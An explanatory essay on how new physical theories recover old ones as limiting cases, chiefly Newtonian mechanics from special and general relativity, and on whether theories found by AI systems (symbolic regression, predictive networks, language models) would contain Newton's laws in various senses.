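# Limiting-case recovery of old theories, and whether AI-discovered theories would contain human physics

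## What recovering an old theory means, and what an AI-discovered theory could be

In physics, a limiting case is a theory whose results a wider theory approaches as some quantity becomes very small or very large. Newtonian mechanics is the standard example, since Einstein's special relativity reduces to it when speeds are tiny compared with the speed of light. New theories in physics have usually recovered the successful results of old ones in a similar way, but the people who built the new theories had all learned the old ones first. AI systems can now find patterns in data without that education, so the history of physics does not settle whether a machine's theory of motion, if it were better than ours, would contain Newton's laws.

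The answer turns on what "in it" means, and on what sort of thing the machine has found.

### Predecessors, successors and approximations

When one theory replaces another, the older is the predecessor and the newer is the successor. They relate roughly as a flat street map relates to a globe. The Earth is round, so every flat map is wrong, but over a few kilometres the error is far smaller than the width of a printed street, so the map works within a city, though not across an ocean. A theory's domain of validity is the range of conditions in which it is a good enough approximation for its users' needs. The flat map is also a limiting case of the globe, because the two agree more closely as the patch of ground gets smaller compared with the Earth's radius.

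Galileo's law of falling bodies stands in this relation to Newton's theory of gravity. Galileo's law gives a body falling near the ground constant acceleration, while in Newton's theory the acceleration depends on the distance to the Earth's centre and so grows slightly on the way down. Over a drop of 100 metres it changes by about 3 parts in 100,000, too little to notice when timing a dropped stone. Strictly, the two theories contradict each other, so "recovering" an old theory means recovering something very close to it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel had used this pair as a model case of deducing an old theory from a new one. His critics replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* recounts, that Newton's theory yields only an approximation to Galileo's law.

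A new theory also need not recover everything its predecessor asserted. Newton held that time passes at the same rate for everyone. Centuries of successful predictions about planets and projectiles supported his equations at low speeds but did not really test that claim. A successor has to account only for the well-confirmed part of a theory, which is the part that tests have supported.

Deriving Newtonian gravity from general relativity explains why the old theory worked for so long and shows when physicists can safely keep using it. The old theory's success also narrows the search for a new one, because physicists can rule out any candidate that doesn't reproduce the known results. Once a new theory exists, recovering the old one counts in its favour. Maxwell's electromagnetic theory won acceptance partly because it reproduced the predictions of the older optics.

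### Two senses of "reduction"

Philosophers and physicists both call this relation reduction, but they use the word in opposite directions. As Robert Batterman explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* (2003), philosophers say the old theory reduces to the new one (Newton's to Einstein's), while physicists say the new theory reduces to the old one in some limit (Einstein's to Newton's).

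Thomas Nickles distinguished the two kinds of reduction in 1973, and they differ in more than word order. His reduction₁ is Nagel's notion, which means deducing the laws of one theory from another with the help of auxiliary assumptions. If the deduced theory uses terms that the other lacks, the deduction also needs "bridge laws" to connect the two vocabularies. For example, temperature is a term in thermodynamics but is not among the basic terms of statistical mechanics, which describes matter as a very large number of molecules. Nickles associated reduction₁ with theories that describe the same phenomena at different levels, and its purpose is explanation.

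His reduction₂ is the physicist's notion, and it fits theories that succeed one another in the same field. It consists of applying some set of operations $O$ to the successor so that the predecessor comes out:

$$O(T_{\text{successor}}) \to T_{\text{predecessor}}$$

The operations may be limits or other approximations, and the arrow stands for mathematical derivation in a broad sense. The purpose here is to justify the old theory's past success and to guide the construction of the new one. Nickles also required the operations to make physical sense. Letting a body's speed become small easily meets this condition because slow bodies exist, but letting a constant of nature go to zero needs a further argument because such constants do not vary.

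The two senses can be combined by deducing a corrected version of the old theory from the new one, then showing that the corrected version becomes the original in a limit. The word "recovery" avoids the clash over direction because it refers to a calculation that starts from the new theory and arrives at the old one.

### Bohr's correspondence principle and the general one

"Correspondence principle" is another phrase with two meanings. The physicist Niels Bohr introduced it in 1920 for something specific to atoms. In his early atomic theory, an electron could occupy only certain orbits, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an atom gave off light when its electron jumped from one orbit to another. In classical physics, the electron instead radiates at the frequencies present in its own motion, a fundamental and its overtones, like a vibrating string. Bohr found several links between the two accounts,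 and scholars still disagree about which link he meant by "correspondence principle".

The philosopher Alisa Bokulich defends a reading on which the principle determines which jumps can happen. If the classical motion contains only the first and third harmonics, the electron can jump only one or three orbits at a time. It can go from orbit 100 to 99 or 97, but not to 98. This rule holds for low-numbered orbits as well as high ones, so it is not a limit. Other readings do involve a limit. On these, the principle is that the classical and quantum values for frequencies, or for the brightness of spectral lines, agree for high-numbered orbits.

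Physics textbooks, at least since Max Born's of 1933, have used "correspondence principle" to mean a general requirement that quantum mechanics reproduce classical results. Bohr did not mean this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohr's Correspondence Principle*. When his colleague Léon Rosenfeld suggested something similar to him, Bohr protested that this was not a principle, only "an obvious requirement for the theory".

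In 1971, the philosopher Heinz Post extended that requirement to the rest of science. By his general correspondence principle, an acceptable new theory must turn into its predecessor under the conditions where tests had confirmed the predecessor well. If any correspondence principle applies to a machine's theory, it is Post's, because Bohr's concerns electrons.

### Three kinds of AI-discovered theory

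The oldest kind of AI-discovered theory is an equation written by a program. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the idea to BACON, a program that Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and others described in 1987. BACON searched tables of measurements for ratios, products and differences that stay constant, and it rediscovered forms of several well-known laws this way. An example of such a constant is the cube of a planet's distance from the Sun divided by the square of its year. This kind of search is now called symbolic regression. In its review of AI in physics, *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev et al., 2026) notes that a later system, AI Feynman, recovered equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*.

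If a new theory is a written equation, a physicist can check recovery on paper by making the relevant quantity small and seeing what remains. Software can also help relate the equation to accepted theory. *Bridging the Gap Between Scientific Laws Derived by AI Systems* (2025) describes AI-Noether, a system that takes accepted axioms and a newly found formula and finds the smallest set of extra axioms needed to derive the formula. It handles only polynomial laws, which excludes the differential equations that make up much of physics.

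A second possibility is a learned model that only predicts. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. GraphCast does something similar for the weather. Both are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. A network takes in numbers, such as the past positions of a planet, and multiplies and adds them using a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, with a simple nonlinear step between rounds, to produce a prediction. The weights start at random values, so the first predictions are useless. Training compares each prediction with the right answer, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and repeats this over a huge number of examples.

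Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network of 109 million weights in this way on ten million simulated solar systems. The training data contained only positions, with no forces or masses, and training reduced the error in predicting the next position. Whatever such a network learns about gravity is stored in its weights. A physicist cannot take its low-speed limit on paper, because the weights include no symbol for speed that could be made small.

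*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that a model that only predicts still deserves the name "theory", since neural networks often fill a theory's role in science by condensing data into a compact form and then predicting new cases. Shalyt and colleagues are more doubtful. They cite the philosopher Mario Bunge's complaint that a theory relating only inputs to outputs has no "conceptual handles" to question or refute. When such a model fails, its makers can retrain it, but they cannot point to the assumption that was wrong. The dispute has limited bearing on recovery, because one can still ask whether a model gives Newton's results and whether it reaches them in anything like the way Newton did.

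The remaining possibility is that a language model writes the theory. Such a model starts from human concepts because it learned from human texts, and recent models use those concepts very well. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports on a test by the physicist Suvrat Raju, who collected 50 unpublished problems that would each take a leading theorist about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 correctly and in several cases found errors in the human solutions. Raju stresses that these were well-defined calculations. Proposing a new theory is a different task, and in July 2026 Shalyt and colleagues found no case in which an AI system had successfully introduced a new principle or mathematical framework in physics.

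If a language model produced a new theory of physics, the theory would probably contain Newton's laws. That would be weak evidence that every good theory must contain them, because the model's training data would have covered Newton many times. Researchers can withhold some of that data. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a "1911 cutoff" test, in which a model trains without any knowledge of general relativity and then has to come up with principles like Einstein's. The training data would still include Newton and two centuries of work by his followers, so the test could show whether a model can go beyond Newton's physics, but not whether a model that had never encountered his laws would arrive at them.

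In practice the kinds mix. Engineers sometimes train a network with a penalty for predictions that violate known equations, so finding human physics in such a network is unsurprising.

### Five ways to contain an old theory

Newton's laws could be "in" a model in a weaker or a stronger sense. Part of the needed vocabulary comes from Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review of what neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists mean by "representation". They separate the information that a system's internal state carries from the format of that information, and both from whether the system actually uses it. With prediction added at one end and explicit statement at the other, there are five strengths of "contain":

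1. *Same predictions.* The model agrees with the old theory wherever tests confirmed the old theory. Example: it puts Mars where Newton's equations put it.
2. *Determination.* The model's internal state, meaning the numbers inside it as it processes an input, fixes the values of the old theory's quantities, however hard they are to extract. Example: two planets with different velocities never leave the network in the same state.
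3. *Easy read-out.* A simple formula extracts those quantities. Example: a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers equals the planet's velocity.
4. *Reliance.* The model uses the quantities when it extrapolates to unfamiliar cases. Example: after seeing the forces on a few planets, it predicts forces on others that fall off with the square of the distance.
5. *Statement.* The model writes the old theory down. Example: it prints $F = ma$.

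Recovering the same predictions is the least demanding kind of recovery and the easiest to test. Ancient astronomers had no notion of gravity, but they forecast eclipses from repeating cycles, and their dates could match those from Newton's theory. In 1956, John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed a definition of reduction that required little more than this. The new theory should explain every observation that the old one explained, and be more powerful. Critics objected that the definition requires no link between the structures of the theories. It counts the oxygen theory of combustion as reducing the phlogiston theory, which chemists discarded.

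A network's internal state can determine a quantity even if the network has done almost no processing. Two successive positions of a planet, and the time between them, determine its average velocity over that interval, so a network that merely kept a copy of its input would pass a test for determination. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them much further before a simple formula could pick the object out.

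The usual test for easy read-out is a linear probe. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) uses one on a network that treats positions as separate symbols, each with its own string of internal numbers. The probe finds the weighted sum of those numbers that best matches the true coordinate, and $R^2$ measures the match, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no linear relation. Before training, the numbers are random and the score is about 0, so a high score afterwards reflects something the network learned.

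Researchers disagree about how much a probe shows. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats a successful linear probe as a decent rule of thumb for whether the rest of a system could use the information, but cites objections that linear formulas are too permissive or too strict. Some small networks trained to repeat sequences store them non-linearly, so a linear probe can miss information that the network contains.

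A probe also cannot show that a network relies on a quantity. Vafa and colleagues point out that when several different sets of quantities can be read from the same network, a probe cannot show which of them the network is using. They test for reliance by briefly retraining the network on a few examples from a new task and looking at how it fills in the rest. The kind of rule a learner tends to adopt when it goes beyond its examples is its inductive bias. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should tend towards rules that depend on masses, relative positions and velocities. Another approach is to alter the internal numbers that seem to encode a quantity and see whether the predictions change to match.

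The five are not ordered so that each includes the ones before it. For example, a language model can print Newton's law of gravitation and then predict an orbit by some other means, while a network that computed with forces at every step might be able to output only positions.

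## How Newtonian mechanics comes out of relativity

Special relativity and Newtonian mechanics give a moving body different amounts of momentum and energy, and the size of the disagreement depends on how fast the body moves compared with light. If $v$ is the body's speed and $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, the ratio that matters is $\beta = v/c$. Most relativistic formulas contain it through the factor

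$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta^2}}$$

which equals 1 for a body at rest and grows without limit as the speed approaches $c$. To recover Newton's formulas, one works out what happens to $\gamma$ when $\beta$ is small.

### Momentum and kinetic energy

In Newtonian mechanics, a body of mass $m$ has momentum $mv$ and kinetic energy $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$. In relativity its momentum is $\gamma mv$, which at least resembles Newton's formula, and its kinetic energy is $(\gamma - 1)mc^2$, which does not. The resemblance appears when one writes $\gamma$ as a series in powers of $\beta^2$:

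$$\gamma = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2 + \tfrac{3}{8}\beta^4 + \tfrac{5}{16}\beta^6 + \dots$$

For small $\beta$ the terms shrink quickly. At a tenth of the speed of light, the first three are 1, 0.005 and 0.0000375. Multiplying the series by $mv$ gives the momentum:

$$p = mv\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2 + \dots\right)$$

For the kinetic energy, the 1 at the front of the series cancels against the 1 in $(\gamma - 1)$. The next term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2$, becomes exactly $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$ when multiplied by $mc^2$, because $\beta^2c^2 = v^2$. Taking that out as a common factor leaves

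$$K = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2\left(1 + \tfrac{3}{4}\beta^2 + \tfrac{5}{8}\beta^4 + \dots\right)$$

In both cases Newton's formula is the first term, and the rest are corrections.

| Speed | $\beta$ | Momentum, relativity ÷ Newton | Kinetic energy, relativity ÷ Newton |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth in its orbit (29.8 km/s) | 0.0001 | 1.000000005 | 1.000000007 |
| A tenth of light speed | 0.1 | 1.005 | 1.0076 |
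| Half of light speed | 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| Nine tenths of light speed | 0.9 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

At the Earth's orbital speed, Newton's formula for kinetic energy gives a value that is too low by about 7 parts in a billion. At $0.1c$ the relativistic value is 0.76 per cent higher than Newton's, and the first correction, $\tfrac{3}{4}\beta^2$, accounts for nearly all of the difference. At $0.9c$ the relativistic value is about 3.2 times Newton's. The first correction alone would give only 1.6 times, so at that speed we can no longer treat relativity as Newtonian mechanics plus a small correction.

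Newton's second law can also be recovered from relativity. *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change* (Rivadulla, 2004) gives the relativistic force needed for an acceleration $a$ as $\gamma^3 ma$ along the direction of motion and $\gamma ma$ across it. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, both are close to $ma$.

Batterman, in *Theories Between Theories* (1995), calls a limit like this one regular, unlike some others in physics, meaning that the relativistic results change smoothly into the Newtonian ones as $\beta^2$ shrinks. The physicist Fritz Rohrlich, whose account Batterman discusses, used $\beta^2$ to estimate the error in the older theory. On that view, the older theory's domain of validity has no sharp edge. The formula $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$ gives kinetic energy to within 1 per cent at speeds up to about 34,000 km/s, but to within one part in a million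 only up to about 350 km/s.

The philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend denied that the $m$ in these formulas means what Newton meant by mass, but the algebra is not in dispute.

### Why low speed is not enough

Momentum and kinetic energy belong to one body at one moment. Newtonian mechanics also has a rule for comparing the measurements of two observers in relative motion, called the Galilean transformation. If the second observer moves at speed $v$ in the $x$ direction, an event that the first observer places at position $x$ and time $t$ has, for the second observer, the position and time

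$$x' = x - vt, \qquad t' = t$$

By the second equation, everyone agrees about when things happen. Relativity uses the Lorentz transformation instead:

$$x' = \gamma(x - vt), \qquad t' = \gamma\left(t - \frac{vx}{c^2}\right)$$

At low speed $\gamma$ is nearly 1, so the position equation becomes the Galilean one. The time equation becomes $t' = t - vx/c^2$, which still differs from Newton's $t' = t$.

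The leftover term grows with distance. It comes from the relativity of simultaneity: two events in different places can happen at the same time for one observer and at different times for another. At the Earth's orbital speed and a distance of one light year, the term is about 52 minutes. Time dilation, the better-known effect in which a moving clock runs slow, comes to only 0.16 seconds over a year at that speed. It is much smaller because it depends on $\beta^2$ rather than $\beta$.

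Baierlein (2006), in *Two myths about special relativity*, described a common misconception about how the Lorentz transformation behaves at low speeds. In a news report, *'Relativity' Speaking* (2006), Miranda Marquit imagined an observer moving at a snail's pace who finds ten minutes between two events that someone else considers simultaneous. Any speed above zero can produce this difference if the events are far enough apart. For a snail that covers a millimetre per second, they would have to be about 5.7 million light years apart, more than twice the distance to the Andromeda galaxy.

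Cutting the series off at a different place doesn't help either. Chen, Sha and colleagues (2022) point out in *On The Low Speed Limits of Lorentz's Transformation* that if one keeps terms up to the first power of $\beta$, the simultaneity term stays. If one drops the first power too, $vt$ also disappears, and the equations describe two observers at rest relative to each other.

The Galilean transformation therefore needs a second condition. Ruzziconi (2026), in *Carrollian Physics and Holography*, states it as $|\Delta x| \ll c|\Delta t|$ and remarks that people often forget it. In words, the distance between two events must be small compared with the distance light could travel in the time between them. To see why this works, compare each shift with the quantity it alters:

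- The shift in position, $vt$, is a fraction $\beta \times (ct/x)$ of $x$.
- The shift in time, $vx/c^2$, is a fraction $\beta \times (x/ct)$ of $t$.

At low speed, if $x$ is much smaller than $ct$, the shift in position matters far more than the shift in time, so one can drop the shift in time. If $x$ is much larger than $ct$, one can drop the shift in position instead. This gives the Carrollian transformation, in which observers agree about places but disagree about times.

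A slow body meets the distance condition. If it moves at speed $u$, two events in its history are $u\Delta t$ apart, which is much less than $c\Delta t$. The condition fails when astronomers compare different bodies at the same moment, but the solar system is small enough that this matters little. Over the distance from the Sun to Neptune, the simultaneity term at the Earth's orbital speed is about 1.5 seconds.

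Light never meets the condition, because a light signal covers exactly $x = ct$. Substituting this into the low-speed Lorentz equations gives $x' = (c - v)t$ and $t' = (1 - v/c)t$, so $x'/t' = c$. Both observers therefore measure the same speed of light even when their relative speed is very low, whereas the Galilean equations would give $c - v$. Chen and colleagues conclude that in electromagnetism one cannot drop the relativistic terms just because everything in the laboratory moves slowly. Dropping some of them also requires assuming that the electric and magnetic fields change slowly.

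### Small ratios and an infinite speed of light

Many textbooks take a shortcut to the Galilean transformation by letting $c$ become infinite. *Special Relativity* (2020) quotes the course by Lev Landau and Evgeny Lifshitz as an example, and objects that the simultaneity term is a first-order correction, which low speed does not remove. The shortcut works algebraically because an infinite $c$ makes both $v/c$ and $x/(ct)$ vanish, which imposes the condition on distance without stating it. *Restoring Invariance to the Mechanical Wave Equation across Inertial Frames* (2026) distinguishes the two ways to get from the low-speed Lorentz equations to the Galilean ones. Either the distance between the events shrinks to zero, or $c$ goes to infinity, which is physically impossible.

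The speed of light $c$ is 299,792 in kilometres per second but 1 in light years per year, so whether it is a large number depends on the units. For this reason, Batterman (2016), in *Notes to Intertheory Relations in Physics*, recommends taking the limit as $(v/c)^2$ goes to zero, since a ratio of two speeds is the same in all units. Letting $v$ alone go to zero also has the drawback that both theories give zero momentum at $v = 0$, and they would agree on that even if neither was a good approximation to the other. The informative result is that the ratio of relativistic to Newtonian momentum, which is $\gamma$, approaches 1.

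Fletcher (2019), in *On the reduction of general relativity to Newtonian gravitation*, takes up a further objection from Rohrlich. A limit in which $c$ grows passes through a series of imaginary worlds, each with a faster speed of light than the last. This connects the mathematics of the two theories, but it cannot explain why Newton's formulas work so well in the actual world, where light has only one speed. Explaining that requires identifying a quantity that is small compared with another in the actual world.

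The formal limit is still useful for comparing the theories as wholes. Simon Saunders explains in *To What Physics Corresponds* (1993) that a slightly modified version of Einstein's derivation produces a transformation with one unknown constant, a speed on which all observers agree. The transformation is Galilean if that speed is infinite and Lorentz's if it is finite. Newton's and Einstein's accounts of space and time are therefore closely related, though an engineer can't work out from this alone how large an error to expect.

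### An equation that stays as it is

Some relativistic formulas do not turn into Newtonian ones at low speeds. A body at rest has energy $E = m_0c^2$, where $m_0$ is its rest mass. The formula contains no $v$, so making $v/c$ small leaves it unchanged, and Newtonian mechanics has no corresponding equation. The philosopher Hans Radder gave this example, and *On correspondence* (Hartmann, 2002) cites it as a problem for Post's principle.

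The energy in question is enormous. Writing out the total energy of a moving body as a series gives

$$E = m_0c^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}m_0v^2 + \dots$$

and at the Earth's orbital speed the first term is about 200 million times the second. Newtonian mechanics managed without it because only changes in energy affect how bodies move, and a constant term drops out of every change. The term does change in nuclear reactions, where the total rest mass is different afterwards, but nobody had tested Newtonian mechanics on those when it earned its reputation.

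Batterman is less troubled than Hartmann because he thinks the equation merely reflects the fact that relativity goes beyond Newtonian mechanics. This seems right if the purpose of recovery is to explain the old theory's success. Each successful Newtonian formula then has to follow from relativity, but relativity can also have formulas with no Newtonian counterpart.

### When the equations agree but the motions separate

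Recovering $F = ma$ shows that the two theories give nearly the same acceleration for a body at each instant. Predicting where the body will be next year requires solving the equation, which adds up the effects of all the instants in between, and small differences can add up too. Saunders argues that the formal limit, with $c$ taken as infinite, doesn't show how quickly the solutions of the two theories approach each other as $v/c$ gets smaller, or for which kinds of force they do so. Settling this requires proofs that bound the difference between the solutions. Saunders reports that such proofs exist for particles in external fields that are smooth and change slowly. Forces between particles are much harder to treat.

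A simulation in *Statistical Predictions for the Dynamics of a Low-Speed System* (Liang and Lan, 2012) shows how much the kind of force matters. A particle receives a sharp kick at regular intervals, and the size of each kick depends on where the particle is. Its average speed is only 0.001 per cent of the speed of light. Liang and Lan simulated up to ten million copies of the particle with slightly different starting points, once with Newton's equations and once with Einstein's.

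With strong kicks the motion was chaotic, so tiny differences grew exponentially. A Newtonian particle and a relativistic one with the same start were about 5 billionths of the maximum possible distance apart after one kick, and the gap then grew by a factor of roughly 3.6 per kick. The two theories' predictions for the average position agreed for 16 kicks and were completely different from the 17th onwards. Their predictions for the spread of positions already differed at the 12th. With weak kicks the motion was regular, and the Newtonian and relativistic paths took about 100 million kicks to diverge.

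Liang and Lan conclude that physicists must use relativity to get correct predictions for such systems, even at low speed. That is true only if the starting point is known extremely precisely. The two theories' chaotic predictions diverged when the initial spread was one part in ten billion. When Liang and Lan made the spread a hundred times wider, the averages and spreads from the two theories continued to agree, because the uncertainty about the starting point grew to cover the whole range of positions before the relativistic correction could matter.

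*Comparison of Newtonian and Special-Relativistic Trajectories with the General-Relativistic Trajectory* (Liang and Lan, 2012) describes another simulation, of a ball bouncing on a vibrating table at about a ten-billionth of the speed of light. When the table vibrated with an amplitude of 0.0102 centimetres, the ball's Newtonian and relativistic paths settled into almost identical patterns. At 0.012 centimetres the motion became chaotic, and the paths diverged at the 55th bounce. The speed was about the same in both cases, so a small $v/c$ does not by itself guarantee that Newton's predictions will stay accurate over time.

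### Newton's law of gravitation

Special relativity leaves out gravity, so Newton's law of gravitation has to come from Einstein's later theory, general relativity. In that theory, matter curves space and time, and a falling body follows the straightest path available to it rather than being pulled by a force.

Recovering Newton's law requires weak gravity as well as slow motion. Gravity is weak when the magnitude of $\phi/c^2$ is small, where $\phi$ is Newton's gravitational potential. At a distance $r$ from a mass $M$, the potential is $-GM/r$, where $G$ is the gravitational constant. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the magnitude of $\phi/c^2$ is about one hundred-millionth. For a planet in a circular orbit, this magnitude equals $\beta^2$, so a planet that meets one condition also meets the other.

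The derivation then has two steps. First, one writes the geometry of space and time as the flat geometry of special relativity plus a small deviation. If the matter producing the gravity moves slowly, its density $\rho$ is the only thing about it that matters much, and Einstein's equations reduce to

$$\nabla^2\phi = 4\pi G\rho$$

This is Poisson's equation, which is Newton's inverse-square law in another form. Second, one works out the straightest path for a slow body. It covers very little space in a given time, so its path depends almost entirely on how gravity changes the rate of clocks from place to place. The body therefore accelerates towards the mass at $GM/r^2$, as in Newton's theory.

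Fletcher points out that calculations like this one cover only a fraction of general relativity. A more general method, the post-Newtonian expansion, adds corrections term by term, but nobody has shown that the sum always converges. Oliynyk and Schmidt (2009), in *Existence of families of spacetimes with a Newtonian limit*, review a more rigorous approach. Jürgen Ehlers put both theories into a single framework with a parameter $\lambda$, which can be thought of as $1/c^2$. The framework is equivalent to general relativity when $\lambda$ is positive and to Newtonian gravity when $\lambda$ is zero. Fletcher uses this framework but keeps the speed of light fixed, interpreting the sequence as $\lambda$ goes to zero as a series of different physical situations under the same laws. He conjectured that every situation Newton's theory allows is the limit of some relativistic sequence, but the question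 was still open when he wrote. He also found that whether a limit exists can depend on which measurable quantities have to agree.

Astronomers had seen the first correction to Newtonian gravity before they had a theory of it. If Mercury were the Sun's only planet, Newton's law would have it retrace the same ellipse for ever. The pull of the other planets makes the ellipse itself turn, by roughly 530 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The observed turning is about 43 arcseconds per century more than that. In general relativity, the ellipse turns by an extra angle on each orbit of

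$$\frac{6\pi GM}{a(1-e^2)c^2}$$

where $a$ is half the length of the ellipse and $e$ measures how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to about a tenth of an arcsecond. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43 arcseconds.

Rivadulla notes that Einstein regarded the discrepancy as a failure of classical mechanics. A modest extension of Newton's theory can repair it. *Gravity between Newton and Einstein* (2019) expands general relativity for a large speed of light and arrives at a theory in which gravity slows clocks but cause and effect work as they do in Newtonian physics. That theory gives the right values for the precession of Mercury's orbit, the bending of light by the Sun, and the reddening of light as it climbs out of a gravitational field.

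## Post's view that new theories keep what worked in old ones

Heinz Post thought that physics normally advances through new theories from which the old formulas can be derived, as Newton's can be from Einstein's. Post, who founded a school of philosophy of science at Chelsea College in London, published his argument in 1971, when many philosophers had come to see the history of science as a series of breaks. Feyerabend, an opponent, called Post's paper "brilliant" and "a partial antidote" to his own view (quoted in French and Kamminga 1993, *Correspondence, Invariance and Heuristics*, a volume of essays in Post's honour).

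Under Post's general correspondence principle, a new theory should "degenerate" into its well-tested predecessor. This makes sense only if the two theories describe at least some of the same events. For example, Newton's and Einstein's theories both describe the orbit of Mars, so one can check whether they agree about it.

### The formula and its symbols

Hartmann writes Post's more careful version as

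$$S^* = T(L|_Q)$$

In words, the well-confirmed part of the old theory equals the new theory after one has restricted it by a condition and translated it.

| Symbol | Meaning | For Newton and relativity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $S$ | The predecessor | Newtonian mechanics, including its claim that time is the same for everyone |
| $S^*$ | The well-confirmed part of $S$ | Newton's formulas for planets, projectiles and machines, to the accuracy of the measurements |
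| $L$ | The successor | Special relativity |
| $Q$ | The condition that restricts $L$ | Speeds far below that of light, and events close together compared with the distance light could travel between them |
| $T$ | The translation | Read rest mass as Newton's mass, and $(\gamma-1)mc^2$ as Newton's kinetic energy |

For kinetic energy, applying $Q$ leaves only slow bodies, for which $(\gamma - 1)mc^2$ is very close to $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$. Applying $T$ means reading $m$ as Newton's mass and the whole expression as Newton's kinetic energy, which gives one of the formulas in $S^*$. The equals sign is stricter than Post's view. Complete reduction hardly ever happens in science, and Post also accepted approximate agreement between theories that contradict each other, as long as the new theory explains what the old one explained.

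The translation can take more than swapping one word for another. Relativity has two quantities that could stand for Newton's mass, the rest mass $m$ and the product $\gamma m$. For slow bodies they are nearly equal, so the choice makes almost no difference to predictions, though Kuhn and Feyerabend thought neither is what Newton meant by mass. In *To What Physics Corresponds*, Simon Saunders matches energy and momentum across the two theories by the part they play in each, which is a better guide than similar-looking formulas. In both theories, energy is the quantity that stays constant because the laws are the same at all times, and momentum is the quantity that stays constant because the laws are the same in all places.

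Scientists can only guess at the extent of $S^*$ while the old theory is still in use. An astronomer in 1800 would have counted Mercury's orbit among Newton's successes, and only later measurements showed that the orbit turns more than Newton's theory predicts. Post accepted that the successful part of a theory may look smaller in light of its successor. Hartmann sees this as a difficulty for philosophers who believe that a core of results survives for all time, since each new theory might shrink the core again.

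A Kuhn loss is something that an old theory explained and its successor does not. In one of Kuhn's examples, the phlogiston theory held that metals resemble one another because they all contain phlogiston, a substance they give off when they burn. The oxygen theory treated metals as elements, and for a long time chemists had no explanation for the resemblance. Post's thesis of zero Kuhn losses is that the whole of $S^*$ also belongs to the well-confirmed part of the new theory. The phlogiston case refutes this only if the lost explanation was part of $S^*$. Chemists had observed that metals are alike, but they had little independent evidence that phlogiston was the reason.

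### History, filter and guide

Post meant the principle partly as a description of the past. He looked through 300 years of physics and chemistry and found only one theory that failed to explain something its predecessor had explained. One of his favourite examples of continuity was the periodic table. Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the elements in 1869 by atomic weight and recurring chemical behaviour, without knowing that atoms had parts. Quantum mechanics later explained the recurrence by the way electrons fill an atom. Atoms turned out to be divisible, but sodium still sits between lithium and potassium in the table. Post concluded that low-level patterns like this one are stable, while the higher-level theories that explain them are less well tested and liable to change.

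He also used the principle as a filter, and advised scientists to consign any theory that fails it to the "wastepaper basket". Passing the filter doesn't make a theory right. In the 1980s, physicists proposed a "fifth force" that would change Newton's law of gravitation at short range. It gives two masses the potential energy

$$V(r) = -\frac{Gm_1m_2}{r}\left(1 + \alpha e^{-r/\lambda}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the new force and $\lambda$ is its range. When the distance $r$ is much larger than $\lambda$, the second term vanishes and Newton's law returns, as Post would require. Experimenters looked for the force and found no convincing sign of it.

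Post valued this principle most as a guide to building theories. He compared using it to studying existing houses before designing new ones. An old theory may even contain features whose importance only becomes clear later, and Post remarked that scientists sometimes build "better than they knew". For example, crystallographers drew crystals as regular lattices about a century before physicists identified the units of those lattices with atoms.

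The only historical exception Post found to his principle was quantum mechanics, the best-tested theory of matter. Its average values can follow classical paths, but it also predicts a spread around those averages, which has no counterpart in classical mechanics. Post concluded that quantum mechanics is incomplete, and so not yet an acceptable successor to classical mechanics. This is an awkward way to deal with a counterexample, because if a failure of the principle always counts against the theory, no episode could count against Post's reading of history. In his defence, quantum mechanics has a problem that doesn't depend on his principle, since physicists still disagree about what happens during a measurement.

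There are other ways to deal with the exception. Nancy Cartwright, whose view Hartmann discusses, thinks that quantum and classical mechanics describe separate sets of phenomena, in which case Post's principle does not apply to them. Saunders considers a view close to Bohr's, on which quantum theory needs classical physics to describe the results of experiments. If so, quantum theory has never replaced classical physics.

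### Laudan's counterexamples

The best-known attack on this picture of science came from Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*. His main target was the view that successful theories are approximately true and that later theories therefore preserve earlier ones as limiting cases. He argued that the history of science is full of exceptions:

- Copernicus dropped the equant, a device that Ptolemy had used to describe the uneven motion of the planets.
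- Newton kept few of the laws of Descartes, who had explained planetary motion by whirlpools of fluid.
- Benjamin Franklin's theory of electricity did not contain the earlier theory of Jean-Antoine Nollet as a limiting case.
- The wave theory of light did without the mechanisms of the particle theory.
- Relativity has no place for the ether, the medium in which light was supposed to travel.

The move from Descartes to Newton involved a real Kuhn loss. Descartes's whirlpools explained why the planets all go round the Sun in the same direction, whereas Newton's laws allow either direction. Astronomers now explain the shared direction by the rotating disc of gas and dust from which the planets formed. That explanation uses Newton's laws, but it also needs a claim about how the solar system began.

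Laudan supported his examples with an argument about what "limiting case" means. He said that an old theory is a limiting case of a new one only if every variable that has a value in the old theory also has one in the new theory, and the values come close to each other under suitable conditions. Ether theories included a value for the ether's density. Relativity has no ether, so it has no such value at any speed, and ether theories therefore can't be limiting cases of it.

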